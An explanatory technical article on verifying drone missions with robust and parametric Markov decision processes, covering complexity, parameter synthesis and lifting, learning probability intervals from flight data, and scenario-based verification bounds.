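Robust value iteration works because it can choose the worst-case probabilities one state at a time. If two states share an unknown parameter p, a value of p that hurts the drone's chances in one state may help them in the other. The worst value overall then depends on how likely the drone is to visit each state, and therefore on the whole model.

Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents a proof that even evaluating a single fixed policy can then be NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known or expected. The proof uses a system that earns a reward whenever it is in its starting state. The probabilities of entering each state must add up to one, just like the probabilities of leaving it, so the probabilities for different states can't be chosen independently. The worst case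 is the one that keeps the system away from the start for as long as possible, and no case is worse than a tour that visits every other state exactly once before returning. Computing the worst case therefore reveals whether such a tour exists, which is a classic hard problem.

The notes also show that an equation like the one above gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor (the weight on later rewards) only if the set of models is s-rectangular, at least after mixtures of its members are added.

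When unknowns are linked, a policy that remembers what happened earlier can also do better than one that does not. For example, if the wind is either favourable all day or unfavourable all day, the drone can use what happened in the first cell to judge the wind in the others.

The problem is much easier with rectangularity, which means that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) proves that, if linear inequalities describe the possible probabilities, the worst-case discounted reward of a fixed policy can be computed in polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given threshold is in NP, so a proposed policy can be checked quickly, but a polynomial-time method for finding one would settle a long-standing open question about games on graphs.

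### Does some value work, do all values, or what share?

An engineer can ask several things about a parameter. Suppose the drone with the two linked cells must get through with probability at least 0.245:

- Does some value of p work? Yes, since p = 0.5 gives 0.25. This is called feasibility, and it is the natural question when p is a design choice, such as a sensor setting.
- Do all values work? No, since p = 0.4 gives 0.24. This is called verification, and it is the question to ask about the wind, which nobody can set.
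- What share of the range works? Every p between about 0.429 and 0.571 does, which is 71% of the range. This does not mean 71% of days, unless all values of p are equally likely. A statement about days needs a probability distribution over the parameter.

This kind of work is generally called parameter synthesis. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) surveys it mainly for parametric Markov chains, where the policy is already fixed. Deciding feasibility is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. If the number of parameters is fixed, feasibility can be decided in polynomial time, so a model with a single unknown wind strength is far easier to analyse than one with a separate unknown for every street.

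If a policy still has to be chosen, the guarantee also depends on whether it is chosen before or after the parameter's value is known. A robust policy is chosen before, so it has to work for every value. Showing that each value has some policy that works is a weaker result, and it only helps a drone that can measure the wind before it sets off.

One way to answer all three questions is to compute the success probability as a formula, like p(1−p) above, but such formulas can become very large. If a drone passes n cells and each has its own gust risk x₁, …, xₙ, its success probability is (1−x₁)(1−x₂)…(1−xₙ), which has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out. In practice, the size varies widely. For a circuit model with about 300,000 states, Jansen and colleagues report a formula of 4,640 terms, computed in about 90 seconds.

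### Cutting the range into pieces

The usual alternative is parameter lifting, which *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) introduced. It treats the parameters at each state as independent, even when states share them, and checks the simpler model that results. This model is an ordinary MDP if the policy is fixed and a two-player game if it is not. If the answer is too pessimistic, the method splits the parameter range into smaller pieces and checks each one.

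Suppose the requirement for the two linked cells is a probability of at least 0.2. Choosing p and 1−p independently over the whole range gives a lower bound of 0.16, which is too low to prove that the requirement holds. If the range is split at 0.5, p is at least 0.4 and 1−p is at least 0.5 in the lower half, so independent choices give a bound of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The upper half gives the same bound by symmetry, so the requirement holds for every p in the range, and the solver still only has to handle independent ranges.

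Narrower pieces bring the bound closer to the true 0.24, but their number grows quickly with the number of parameters. Cutting each of 15 ranges in half gives 32,768 pieces. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters, unless the links between states have little effect.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of cuts by merging steps that share a parameter before treating steps as independent. Merging the two cells gives a single step with probability p(1−p), whose range is exactly 0.24 to 0.25, so no cut is needed. In the paper's own small example, the probability of reaching a target must stay below 0.2. The true maximum is 0.175, but treating the ranges as independent gives a bound of 0.294. Proving the requirement takes at least six checks with cutting alone, but only one after merging. On some benchmarks with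 up to 100 parameters, the method finished within seconds where ordinary parameter lifting had failed.

Cutting also shows how much of the parameter space is good or bad, because each piece is proved good, proved bad or left undecided. In the 2016 paper, lifting decided at least 95% of the parameter space fairly quickly. The last few percent can take much longer, because pieces that cross the boundary between good and bad values always need another cut. In one example from the survey, a distributed algorithm with a single parameter, lifting decided 64% of the range within milliseconds and only another 2% in the following hour. A solver for polynomial inequalities decided 99% of the same range in 15 seconds. On the survey's circuit model with two parameters, lifting was faster than the solver.

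The two main tools, PRISM and Storm, can both check interval MDPs. According to Suilen and colleagues, PRISM makes these models slightly easier to write, while Storm has the stronger methods for parametric models.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

A common objection to planning only for the worst wind is that it may be too conservative, because the wind does not depend on the drone's policy. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection, using a drone as its example.

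The guarantee holds for any wind within the ranges, and the opponent is only a way to compute the minimum. The objection is stronger when choosing a policy, because a robust solver compares policies only by their worst cases. It treats two policies as equal if their worst cases are equal, even if one is better in all other conditions.

Suppose one corridor has a gust risk of exactly 0.1 and another has one between 0.02 and 0.1. Both have a robust value of 0.9. The second corridor is never worse and probably better, but a robust solver may return either.

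Abate and colleagues say that one policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the set and better in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They prove that if the set is s-rectangular, some policy is always both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. In many cases a second run of the solver finds such a policy. The first run keeps all the actions that are optimal in the worst case, and the second chooses among them by their best case. If actions are still tied, the full algorithm compares how fast the value improves as the probabilities move away from the worst case.

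In tests with PRISM, a robot on a grid could make each move in two ways, one with a fixed chance of slipping and one with a range of chances whose upper end was that same fixed chance. PRISM tended to keep whichever optimal action came first in the model file. When the fixed version came first, PRISM chose the better action in only 21% to 23% of states. With the second run, it did so in every state. The second run raised the computing time on the largest grid, which had 10,000 states, from about 49 to 54 seconds.

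But best-effort policies only break ties between policies with the same worst case. In the two-route example, the short route's worst case is 0.774 and the long route's is 0.716, so the drone still takes the short route. It gives up the long route's 0.885 under the central estimates in case the gust risk is 0.08, which may be very unlikely. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case, but this would help here only if "nearly" allowed a loss of almost 0.06.

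To justify the long route, an engineer would need either a narrower range or some idea of how likely its upper end is. In his thesis *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, Badings (2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. When only the set of possible parameter values is known, a robust policy has to be designed for the worst of them. When their probability distribution is also known, the policy can be designed to handle, for example, all but the rarest 1% of conditions.

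## How are the probabilities learned from flight data?

The probability ranges in an interval MDP usually come from counts of observed transitions. The engineer flies or simulates the drone many times and records each state, the action taken, and the state that followed. The engineer then uses statistics to compute ranges that contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence. A model with thousands of transitions needs a lot of data before these ranges are narrow enough to be useful, which is why much recent research is about getting narrower ranges from the same data.

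### From counts to an interval MDP

Suppose the drone tries to fly straight ahead n times from one state and drifts sideways k times. The natural estimate of the drift probability is k/n. Because the next state in an MDP depends only on the current state and action, the trials behave like tosses of the same biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees, with probability at least 1−γ, that the true drift probability lies within

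k/n ± √( ln(2/γ) / 2n ).

A statement about the whole mission depends on all the ranges being right at once. To keep the probability of any error in the model to at most δ (here an error probability, not the transition function), the usual method sets γ = δ/N for each of the N unknown transitions. The chance that at least one range is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is N × δ/N = δ. This limit, called the union bound, holds even if the errors are related.

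For example, a drone might try an action 1,000 times and drift 100 times, in a model with 10,000 unknown transitions. With δ = 0.001, γ is 10⁻⁷ and the margin is √(16.8/2,000) ≈ 0.092, so the drift probability is between 0.008 and 0.192.

With confidence 1−δ, the ranges include the true MDP. Robust value iteration computes the mission success probability under the worst MDP in those ranges, which gives a lower bound on the true probability. If the short route's two cells both have this range, and any drift there hits an obstacle, the bound is 0.808² ≈ 0.65, compared with 0.81 for the plain estimate. The bound holds for all policies simultaneously, including one computed from the same data. If nobody has tried an action, its ranges run from 0 to 1, and a robust policy will avoid it wherever the outcome matters.

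Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, describe the division of δ as a practical limitation, because large models then need many samples. In this example, the division has a fairly small effect. It widens the margin from 0.062, the value for a single unknown transition, to 0.092, and the drone would need 2.2 times as many trials to bring it back to 0.062. The need for a separate 1,000 trials for each action in each state adds more to the total number of trials.

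### Narrower ranges from the same counts

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval is specific to trials with only two outcomes, like those here. Its upper end is the drift probability at which 100 or fewer drifts in 1,000 trials would occur with probability γ/2, and its lower end is the drift probability at which 100 or more would occur with probability γ/2. In the example, the interval is 0.057 to 0.159, which raises the bound for the short route from 0.65 to 0.71.

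The difference is larger for rare events. If the drone never drifted in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on its drift probability would be 0.092 with Hoeffding's inequality but only 0.017 with Clopper–Pearson. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson in all its experiments because its bounds are typically tighter.

A third formula, the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, gives ranges about as narrow. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) lists it among the methods that always reach the stated confidence. However, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that it does not always do so when the confidence level is high and the probability is close to 0 or 1. Drone models tend to meet both conditions,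 because the union bound demands very high confidence for each range and crashes are rare, so Clopper–Pearson would be the safer choice. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) used the Wilson interval for several benchmarks, including a drone with 4,096 states and 86,912 transitions.

Meggendorfer and colleagues also reduce the data needed by estimating fewer probabilities. An action with two outcomes needs only one range, because the two probabilities add up to one. If the drone can move back and forth within a group of states indefinitely, the exact probabilities inside the group don't affect whether it can eventually reach the goal, so only the actions that can leave the group need estimates. Together with the better intervals, these steps reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

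### Pooling transitions that share a probability

A parametric MDP can reduce the need for data much further. If the model gives two transitions in different states the same formula, they have the same probability, and trials of either are equally informative about it. Parameter tying therefore adds their counts together, and divides δ among the distinct formulas instead of all the transitions.

Suppose the 10,000 transitions share ten formulas, and the drone has tried the actions that use this formula 100,000 times in total and drifted 10,000 times. Then γ is 10⁻⁴ and the margin is √(9.9/200,000) ≈ 0.007. Nearly all of the improvement comes from pooling the trials, since dividing δ by ten instead of 10,000 would on its own have reduced the margin only from 0.092 to 0.070. Without pooling, the drone would need about 170,000 trials of this one action to get the same margin.

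| Method | Range for the drift probability | Lower bound for the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, 1,000 trials | 0.008 to 0.192 | 0.65 |
| Clopper–Pearson, 1,000 trials | 0.057 to 0.159 | 0.71 |
| Hoeffding, 100,000 pooled trials | 0.093 to 0.107 | 0.80 |

But tying only works if the formulas are identical. In the earlier example, the long route has a risk of w per cell and the short route a risk of 0.04 + 2w, where w is the wind strength. The same wind determines both risks, but the counts from the two routes can't be added together.

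### Projecting the ranges onto the parameters

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) solves this problem by finding the parameter values that fit all the ranges at once. Suppose flights along the long route put its risk per cell between 0.02 and 0.04, so w is in that range too. A few flights along the short route put its risk per cell between 0.09 and 0.20, which means that w is between 0.025 and 0.08. Both ranges hold only if w is between 0.025 and 0.04. The short route's risk per cell is then at most 0.12, and the lower bound on its probability of success rises from 0.80² = 0.64 to 0.88² ≈ 0.77, mostly because of flights along the long route. The method can also narrow the range of a transition that the drone has never tried.

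With several parameters, each range rules out part of the parameter space, and the remaining values form a region. This region contains the true parameters with confidence 1−δ, because they can be outside it only if at least one range is wrong.

Using the region exactly is NP-hard in general, because the parameters link different states. In the earlier example, two linked cells have survival probabilities p and 1−p. If the data show that both are between 0.3 and 0.6, the separate ranges give a lower bound of 0.3² = 0.09. Projection narrows p to between 0.4 and 0.6, which raises the bound to 0.24. If the opponent may pick a different p in each cell, the bound is only 0.16, but it is easier to compute.

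Schnitzer and colleagues compare three relaxations of this kind:

- The rectangular relaxation lets the opponent choose a new point in the region for each state and action. The outcomes of a single action remain consistent with each other. The solver has to solve a small linear program for every state and action in every round.
- The expression-wise relaxation computes the lowest and highest value of each formula over the region before solving starts. The result is an ordinary interval MDP with narrower ranges.
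- The parameter-wise relaxation computes only the lowest and highest value of each parameter and derives the ranges from those. This takes fewer linear programs but loses the links between parameters. If the region shows only that two parameters add up to 1, their average must be 0.5, but this relaxation allows anything from 0 to 1.

Each relaxation includes every model in the region, so its robust value is a valid lower bound. The rectangular relaxation is the tightest, followed by the expression-wise one, which is never looser than the original ranges. The parameter-wise relaxation can be tighter or looser than the original ranges.

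Formulas that multiply parameters need one more step, because linear programs can't include such products. Suppose p is between 0.2 and 0.6 and q is between 0.1 and 0.3. Their product is then between 0.02 and 0.18, but it can't be 0.02 when p is 0.6, because 0.6 times the smallest q is 0.06. McCormick envelopes are four linear inequalities that exclude many of these impossible combinations of p, q and their product. The method replaces each product with these inequalities, then repeatedly narrows the ranges of p and q, which tightens the inequalities.

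The same inequalities help when a state combines parts that change independently, such as a drone's position and the condition of its camera. Learning a separate set of ranges for each part, as in the 2025 study of factored MDPs, takes far fewer samples than learning ranges for every combination. PRISM multiplies the endpoints of the ranges when it combines such parts, so the result can be more pessimistic than necessary.

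### How much the parameters help

For their main comparison, Schnitzer and colleagues simulated 100,000 trajectories in each of six benchmarks and computed bounds with confidence 0.999. In one benchmark, an aircraft must cross a grid without entering the collision zone around an oncoming aircraft whose vertical movements are uncertain. The largest version has 294,458 states and about 4.3 million transitions, but only 2,881 distinct formulas. In another benchmark, a Mars rover must reach a target while staying in contact through two unreliable channels. A third models an underwater glider in ocean currents, and a fourth models customers.

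The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the value of the policy that is best in the true model. The first two rows are success probabilities, and the others are expected time and expected cost.

| Benchmark | Tying only | Parameter-wise | Expression-wise | Rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, largest | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.550 to 0.928 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 0.769 to 0.838 |
| Rover, largest | 0 to 0.877 | 0.044 to 0.922 | 0.599 to 0.635 | over 2 hours |
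| Glider, largest | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.1 | 75.6 to 76.0 | over 2 hours |
| Customers, smallest | 38.4 to 49.3 | 16.6 to 5,422 | 39.8 to 45.0 | 39.8 to 45.0 |

For the rover, tying alone could not show that the policy ever succeeds, while the expression-wise relaxation proved a success probability of at least 0.599 from the same data. That relaxation is probably the best default. On the largest aircraft model it took about 15 minutes, compared with 11 for tying alone and 74 for the rectangular relaxation. It can be too slow for models with a very large number of formulas, and it ran out of time on a betting game with about 185,000.

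The team also tested learning during operation. Each time the number of trials of an action doubled, the program rebuilt the model and switched to the policy that would be best if the remaining uncertainty turned out favourably. This made the simulated agent explore promising actions it knew little about. Using the parameters gave the same guarantees with as few as a tenth of the trajectories.

All of the data came from simulators that follow the assumed formulas exactly. The experiments therefore show how much correct formulas help, but not how often engineers would get them right for a real drone.

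### When no parameter value fits

Sometimes the region is empty. Suppose more data put the survival probability in each of the two linked cells between 0.3 and 0.45. The first range requires p to be at most 0.45 and the second requires it to be at least 0.55, so no value of p fits.

If the formulas are correct, the true parameters lie in the region with probability at least 1−δ, so an empty region has a probability of at most δ. With δ = 0.001, an empty region is strong evidence that the formulas are wrong. For example, wind that helps in the first street may hinder less in the second than the engineer assumed. An ordinary interval MDP would not reveal such an error, because it treats each range independently.

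In that case, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest going back to the original ranges. If those ranges came from pooled counts, they still rely on the assumption that transitions with the same formula have the same probability, so the safest fallback is to recompute them without pooling.

Pooling can also hide an error from the test. Suppose the model uses one drift probability for all streets, but the true value is 0.05 in half of the trials and 0.15 in the other half. Pooling all 100,000 trials would give a range of about 0.093 to 0.107. This range contains neither true value, but the region need not be empty. Separate ranges for the two groups, with 50,000 trials each, would have margins of about 0.01 and would not overlap. It therefore makes sense to compare groups before pooling them.

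In the delivery-drone example of *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), a designer may first assume that two probabilities are equal because both depend on signal strength, and later need a separate parameter for each. With few flights, the ranges are so wide that even bad formulas usually fit, so a non-empty region does not prove that the formulas are right.

### Estimating mission success directly

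Statistical model checking can avoid estimating transition probabilities. It runs complete missions under a fixed policy, counts the successes and computes one confidence interval for the mission success probability. Because it estimates only this probability, δ does not have to be divided among several estimates. If 810 of 1,000 flights along the short route succeeded, Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower bound of 0.75 with confidence 0.999. The interval MDP gave a lower bound of 0.65 from 1,000 trials per cell, or 0.71 with Clopper–Pearson.

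The number of runs needed depends on the desired precision and confidence, not on the size of the model. According to Budde and colleagues, estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs using Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 using Clopper–Pearson. In the detailed simulator of Hoffmann and colleagues, even 9,701 runs would take about two weeks. Ireland and colleagues' 2,000 missions had a success rate of 0.875, which gives a margin of error of about 0.015 using Clopper–Pearson.

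The main disadvantage is that the result applies to only one policy. A different policy needs new flights, and a team that tests many policies and keeps the best one has to divide δ among them. With an interval MDP, the engineer can compare all policies using the same data and see which uncertain transition causes a low bound.

Many tools for statistical model checking also use intervals that miss the true probability more often than their stated confidence level allows. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution has zero width if all runs succeed. If the true crash probability is 0.01, 50 runs in a row succeed about 60% of the time, and the interval then rules out any risk of a crash. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same 50 successes extends from 0.929 to 1 at confidence 0.95. In the survey by Budde and colleagues, five of eight tools used a sound method by default for a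 fixed number of runs, but PRISM 4.8.1 did not.

Only two of ten tools had a sound default when the user specifies a precision instead of a number of runs. The usual mistake is to check the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. The stopping time then depends on the results, so even Clopper–Pearson intervals no longer have the stated confidence. A safer method is to calculate the number of runs beforehand, assuming the worst case, a success rate of one half.

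Estimates of averages, such as expected battery use, can also be unreliable because a very rare but very large value can dominate the average. In one small model of this kind, a 95% confidence interval based on the normal distribution and computed from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time. A sound interval requires an upper limit on the possible values, such as the battery's capacity in the case of energy use.

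### What has to stay fixed

The methods that learn an interval MDP assume that the engineer knows the states and can tell which one the drone is in. Otherwise the program adds trials to the wrong counts. Most of these methods also assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities. The solver can then keep the lower end of every range just above zero, as in the earlier examples.

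If engineers don't know which transitions are possible, they can instead assume a minimum probability for each possible outcome of an action, such as 0.01. The chance of missing a particular possible outcome in 1,000 trials of that action is then at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so they can rule out outcomes that never occurred with high confidence. But they have to justify the 0.01, and some dangerous failures are much rarer than that.

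For missions without a time limit, we also can't say in advance how much data will be enough. Suilen and colleagues call the guarantees in this case "anytime" or "best-effort", meaning the bound is valid whenever learning stops but may be loose. The hovering drone for which value iteration gave a wrong answer is an extreme example, because learning its success probability from individual transitions requires distinguishing probabilities of around 10⁻⁷. Statistical model checking avoids this difficulty if each flight ends within a reasonable time, and it doesn't require knowledge of the states or transitions.

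Both approaches assume that the probabilities stay the same while the drone collects data, as *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) points out for model learning. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) developed a Bayesian alternative for changing conditions. Each probability range starts from a prior guess and a number for how strongly to trust it. New data usually narrow the range, but widen it again if they contradict it. This lets the model follow a change in the wind, but the ranges no longer have a proven confidence level, as Meggendorfer and colleagues note.

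Real weather easily violates this assumption. If the drift probability is 0.02 on calm days and 0.18 on windy days, and half the trials come from each, the estimate will be close to 0.10. More trials narrow the range around 0.10, even though the probability is not 0.10 on either kind of day. Trials from the same day are also not independent observations of the weather. A thousand trials on one windy afternoon can measure that afternoon's drift probability quite well, but they provide only one sample of the weather.

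## What does checking thousands of sampled weather conditions prove?

A drone that flies all year needs a guarantee that covers many kinds of weather. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2022) treats each day's weather as a random draw. It samples thousands of possible days, uses Storm to check a separate model for each, and calculates from the number of failures a lower bound on the share of all days that would pass.

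### A different model for each day

The method adds a probability distribution over the parameters of a parametric MDP. Badings and colleagues call the result an uncertain parametric MDP. Drawing one set of parameter values from the distribution gives an ordinary MDP, called the sampled model. The values change from day to day, so even perfect records of past days would not be enough to determine tomorrow's. Schnitzer and colleagues, by contrast, learned parameters from data on the assumption that there was a single true set of values, which more data would let them estimate more precisely.

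Written as a formula, the satisfaction probability is

F = ∫ I(u) dP(u),

where u is a set of parameter values, P is their distribution, and I(u) is 1 if the model with those values meets the specification and 0 if it does not.

On the long route from the earlier example, a day meets the 0.85 requirement if its risk per cell, w, is at most 0.0398. If w were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.05, the satisfaction probability would be 0.0398/0.05, or about 0.80.

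Such a calculation is rarely possible for realistic models, because the formula for the success probability can become too large to compute and nobody knows the exact distribution of the weather. Sampling only needs independent draws from that distribution, whatever its shape. Each draw sets all the parameters together, so links between them, such as the same wind blowing in two neighbouring streets, carry over into the sampled model.

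Sampling also gives a more useful answer than checking whether the drone can succeed under every possible parameter value. A single rare storm in which no policy can succeed would make that check fail, even if the drone could fly on almost every other day.

### Draw, check and count

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N sets of parameter values independently from the distribution.
2. For each set, have Storm compute the highest mission success probability that any policy can achieve.
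3. Count how many of the N results fall short of the required probability.
4. Turn N, the number of failures and the chosen confidence into a lower bound η on the satisfaction probability.

A day passes if at least one policy is good enough for it, and different days may need different policies.

Suppose an engineer samples ten days for the long route. On eight of them, the success probability is between 0.867 and 0.961. On the other two, it is 0.842 and 0.815. The engineer can then bound the share of all days on which the success probability is at least 0.815, the worst result in the sample. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the original requirement of 0.85, which two of the ten days fail, and bound the share of all days that meet it.

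### When the worst sampled day sets the threshold

The first kind of statement has a short proof. Imagine all possible days ranked by success probability, and call the best share η of them the good days. The claim "at least a share η of days do as well as the worst sampled day" is false only if the worst sampled day is itself a good day. In that case all N sampled days must be good days. Each draw is a good day with probability η, so this happens with probability η^N. Setting η^N equal to the permitted error probability δ gives

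η = δ^(1/N).

For ten samples and 90% confidence, η is 0.1^(1/10) ≈ 0.794. The engineer can therefore say, with 90% confidence, that the long route has a success probability of at least 0.815 on at least 79.4% of days. With 100 samples, η would be 0.977. At 99% confidence, η falls to 0.631 for ten samples and 0.955 for 100.

Solving for N shows how many samples a given claim needs:

| Share of days, η | Samples for 99.9% confidence | Samples for 99.9999% confidence |
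|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 13,809 |

Raising confidence takes relatively few extra samples. Cutting the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed, whereas cutting the share of uncovered days to a tenth of its value takes about ten times as many.

The proof is a special case of the scenario approach, which control theorists developed for optimization under uncertainty. The problem is to find the highest threshold that a share η of all days would meet. This is very hard to solve directly, so the scenario approach instead finds the highest threshold that all the sampled days meet, which is the worst sampled result.

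However, the engineer cannot choose the threshold. More samples raise η, but they also tend to include worse days, which lowers the performance the engineer can promise. Badings and colleagues demonstrated this on a communication protocol, where the threshold was an upper limit on an expected total. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples raised η from 0.9954 to 0.9995 at 99% confidence. When they repeated the experiment 10,000 times at each sample size, the limit was looser on average with 10,000 samples, though it varied less.

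An engineer can reduce the effect of a few terrible days by deciding beforehand how many of the worst samples to discard. With 100 samples and the two worst discarded, the third-worst day sets the threshold, and η at 90% confidence falls from 0.977 to about 0.948. Badings stresses in his thesis that this choice must not depend on the results.

### When the requirement comes first

Drone operators usually have a fixed requirement, such as 0.85 or 0.9, and do not know how many sampled days will fail it. For this case, Badings and colleagues prove a second theorem. If k of the N sampled days fail, then with confidence 1−δ the satisfaction probability is at least t, where t solves

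Σ C(N,i) · (1−t)^i · t^(N−i) = δ/N, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

Here C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i days out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true satisfaction probability is t. If every sampled day fails, the bound is 0.

For the long route, two failures in ten give a bound of 0.388 at 90% confidence. Twenty failures in 100 give a bound of 0.654, although the observed pass rate is 80% in both cases.

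Dividing by N lowers the bound. The proof does this because it uses the result about discarded days, in which the engineer chooses how many days to discard before sampling. The number of failures is known only after sampling and could be anything from 0 to N−1, so the proof applies the result to all N possibilities and divides δ among them.

This caution is unnecessary for a single requirement fixed in advance. Each sampled day passes independently with probability equal to the satisfaction probability, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval then gives an exact bound, using the same equation with δ instead of δ/N on the right-hand side.

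The exact bound does not require dividing δ, because only one event can make it wrong. For any given true satisfaction probability, the bound is too high exactly when the number of failures is at or below a certain cut-off. The equation keeps the probability of this event at or below δ.

| Sampled days | Failures | Theorem's bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.388 | 0.55 |
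| 100 | 20 | 0.654 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

All the bounds in the table have 90% confidence. The gap is large for small samples and narrows as the sample grows.

The theorem's bounds for all N possible numbers of failures hold at the same time, so they cover even requirements the engineer chooses after seeing the results. From the same 100 samples, an engineer could report one bound for a success probability of 0.85 and another for 0.9, and both would be correct with the stated confidence. The exact binomial bound covers only one requirement, chosen beforehand.

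### The corrected theorem

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs*, an earlier conference paper by Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), had different versions of both theorems. The journal paper corrects an error in the earlier proof, which put the observed number of failures into the result about discarded days, even though that result requires the number to be fixed in advance. The new theorem accounts for this by dividing by N, which lowers the bound from about 0.67 to 0.654 for 20 failures in 100.

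The bound for samples that all pass changed in the other direction. The old bound was calculated as if the optimization problem had two quantities to choose, although only the threshold is free. For ten samples at 90% confidence, it was 0.66 instead of 0.794.

Both old formulas give lower numbers than the exact binomial bound, so the bounds they give are still valid for a requirement fixed before sampling. This holds even though the published proof was invalid.

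### Why a larger model needs no more samples

None of these formulas contains the number of states, transitions or parameters, so a larger model doesn't need more samples. Storm computes a single number for each sampled model, and that number either meets the requirement or doesn't. The statistics only concern how often the sampled models pass. Similarly, a pollster doesn't need to survey more people for a harder yes-or-no question.

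In the general scenario approach, the number of samples does depend on how many quantities the optimization has to choose. With d such quantities, the probability that the solution fails on more than a share ε of cases is at most

Σ C(N,i) · ε^i · (1−ε)^(N−i), with the sum running from i = 0 to d−1.

Here d is 1 because the engineer chooses only the threshold, so the sum reduces to (1−ε)^N. The 900 weather parameters of a drone model do not count towards d, because the engineer does not choose them.

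In its other benchmarks, the team calculated a lower bound on the share of parameter values that pass and another on the share that fail, each from 25,000 samples with 99.99% confidence. For a consensus protocol with 272 states, the bounds were 0.290 and 0.676, which leaves 0.034 undecided. For an anonymity protocol with 8.4 million states, they were 0.420 and 0.544, which leaves 0.036 undecided.

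Computing time does depend on the model, but not only on its size. Checking 1,000 samples took 0.17 seconds for the model with 8.4 million states and 157 seconds for a circuit model with about 870,000 states.

If all parameter values are equally likely, parameter lifting can answer a similar question without statistical error, because the share of the range that it proves good is a guaranteed lower bound on the satisfaction probability. But it cannot handle 900 parameters or an unknown distribution.

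Other researchers have used the scenario approach for related questions. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) uses samples to approximate the function that maps parameter values to a success probability, so that engineers can plot it or look for counterexamples. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (Oura and Ito, 2025) applies the approach to questions of cause and effect in the same kind of model.

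### The drone in the valley

For their main experiment, Badings and colleagues modelled a drone that carries a load from one end of a valley to the other while avoiding obstacles. The state consists of the drone's grid cell, the current weather (sunny or stormy) and the general wind direction. The drone can move north, south, east, west, up or down. The wind can also push it one cell downwind, with a probability that depends on the wind speed.

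The model has about 10,000 states and 900 parameters. The parameters describe how the weather affects the drone in each zone of the valley and how the weather and wind may change during the day. A day counts as a pass if some policy reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9.

The team tried three distributions over the parameters. In the first, all weather conditions are equally likely in each zone. In the second, wind that pushes the drone north is twice as likely as wind in other directions, and in the third, wind that pushes it west is twice as likely. The team assumed these distributions for the experiment, but suggests that historical weather data could supply a real one.

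The table shows the results at 99.99% confidence. Applying the same theorem to the failures gives the upper bounds, and the failure rates were calculated from the published bounds.

| Wind | Sampled days that failed | Lower bound on satisfaction probability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions equally likely | about 7% | 0.906 | 0.946 |
| Stronger towards the north | about 20% | 0.770 | 0.832 |
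| Stronger towards the west | about 20% | 0.768 | 0.831 |

In the first case, a typical flight goes almost directly to the target. In the other two, the best policy takes different routes to allow for the stronger wind, and there are more days on which no policy is good enough.

The number of samples is 1,000 in the paper's text but 5,000 in its table of results. The results fit 5,000, because the two bounds in the first row are 0.04 apart, and 1,000 samples with the same failure rate would have put them almost 0.09 apart. The 1,000 may be left over from the conference paper, which used that many. The team has published its code and experiment files as *Experiments for 'Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs'* (2022).

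With 5,000 samples, the choice of formula matters little. The exact binomial bound would be about 0.913 instead of 0.906 in the first case, and about 0.01 higher in the other two. Lowering the confidence to 90% would raise the theorem's bound only to 0.911.

Drawing and checking 5,000 models took 9.5 minutes on average on a computer with 32 cores, or about 0.11 seconds per model. The conference paper had a larger version of the problem, with 266,880 states and 2,500 parameters. In that version, the drone also had to return to its starting point, and the less favourable winds were five times as likely as the others, rather than twice as likely. With 1,000 samples and a confidence of 99.9999%, the bounds were 0.86, 0.78 and 0.75, and each took about 22 minutes on a computer with eight cores.

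### What "at least 90.6% of days" means

The first result, a combined claim of the kind described earlier, is that at least 90.6% of days pass, though up to one flight in ten may still fail on such a day. Drawing the 5,000 samples had at most a one in 10,000 chance of giving a bound that is too high.

On average, the drone can meet the requirement on at least 330 days a year, though a particular year may have fewer by chance. This result suits Badings and colleagues' question of whether a design is good enough to fly on most days.

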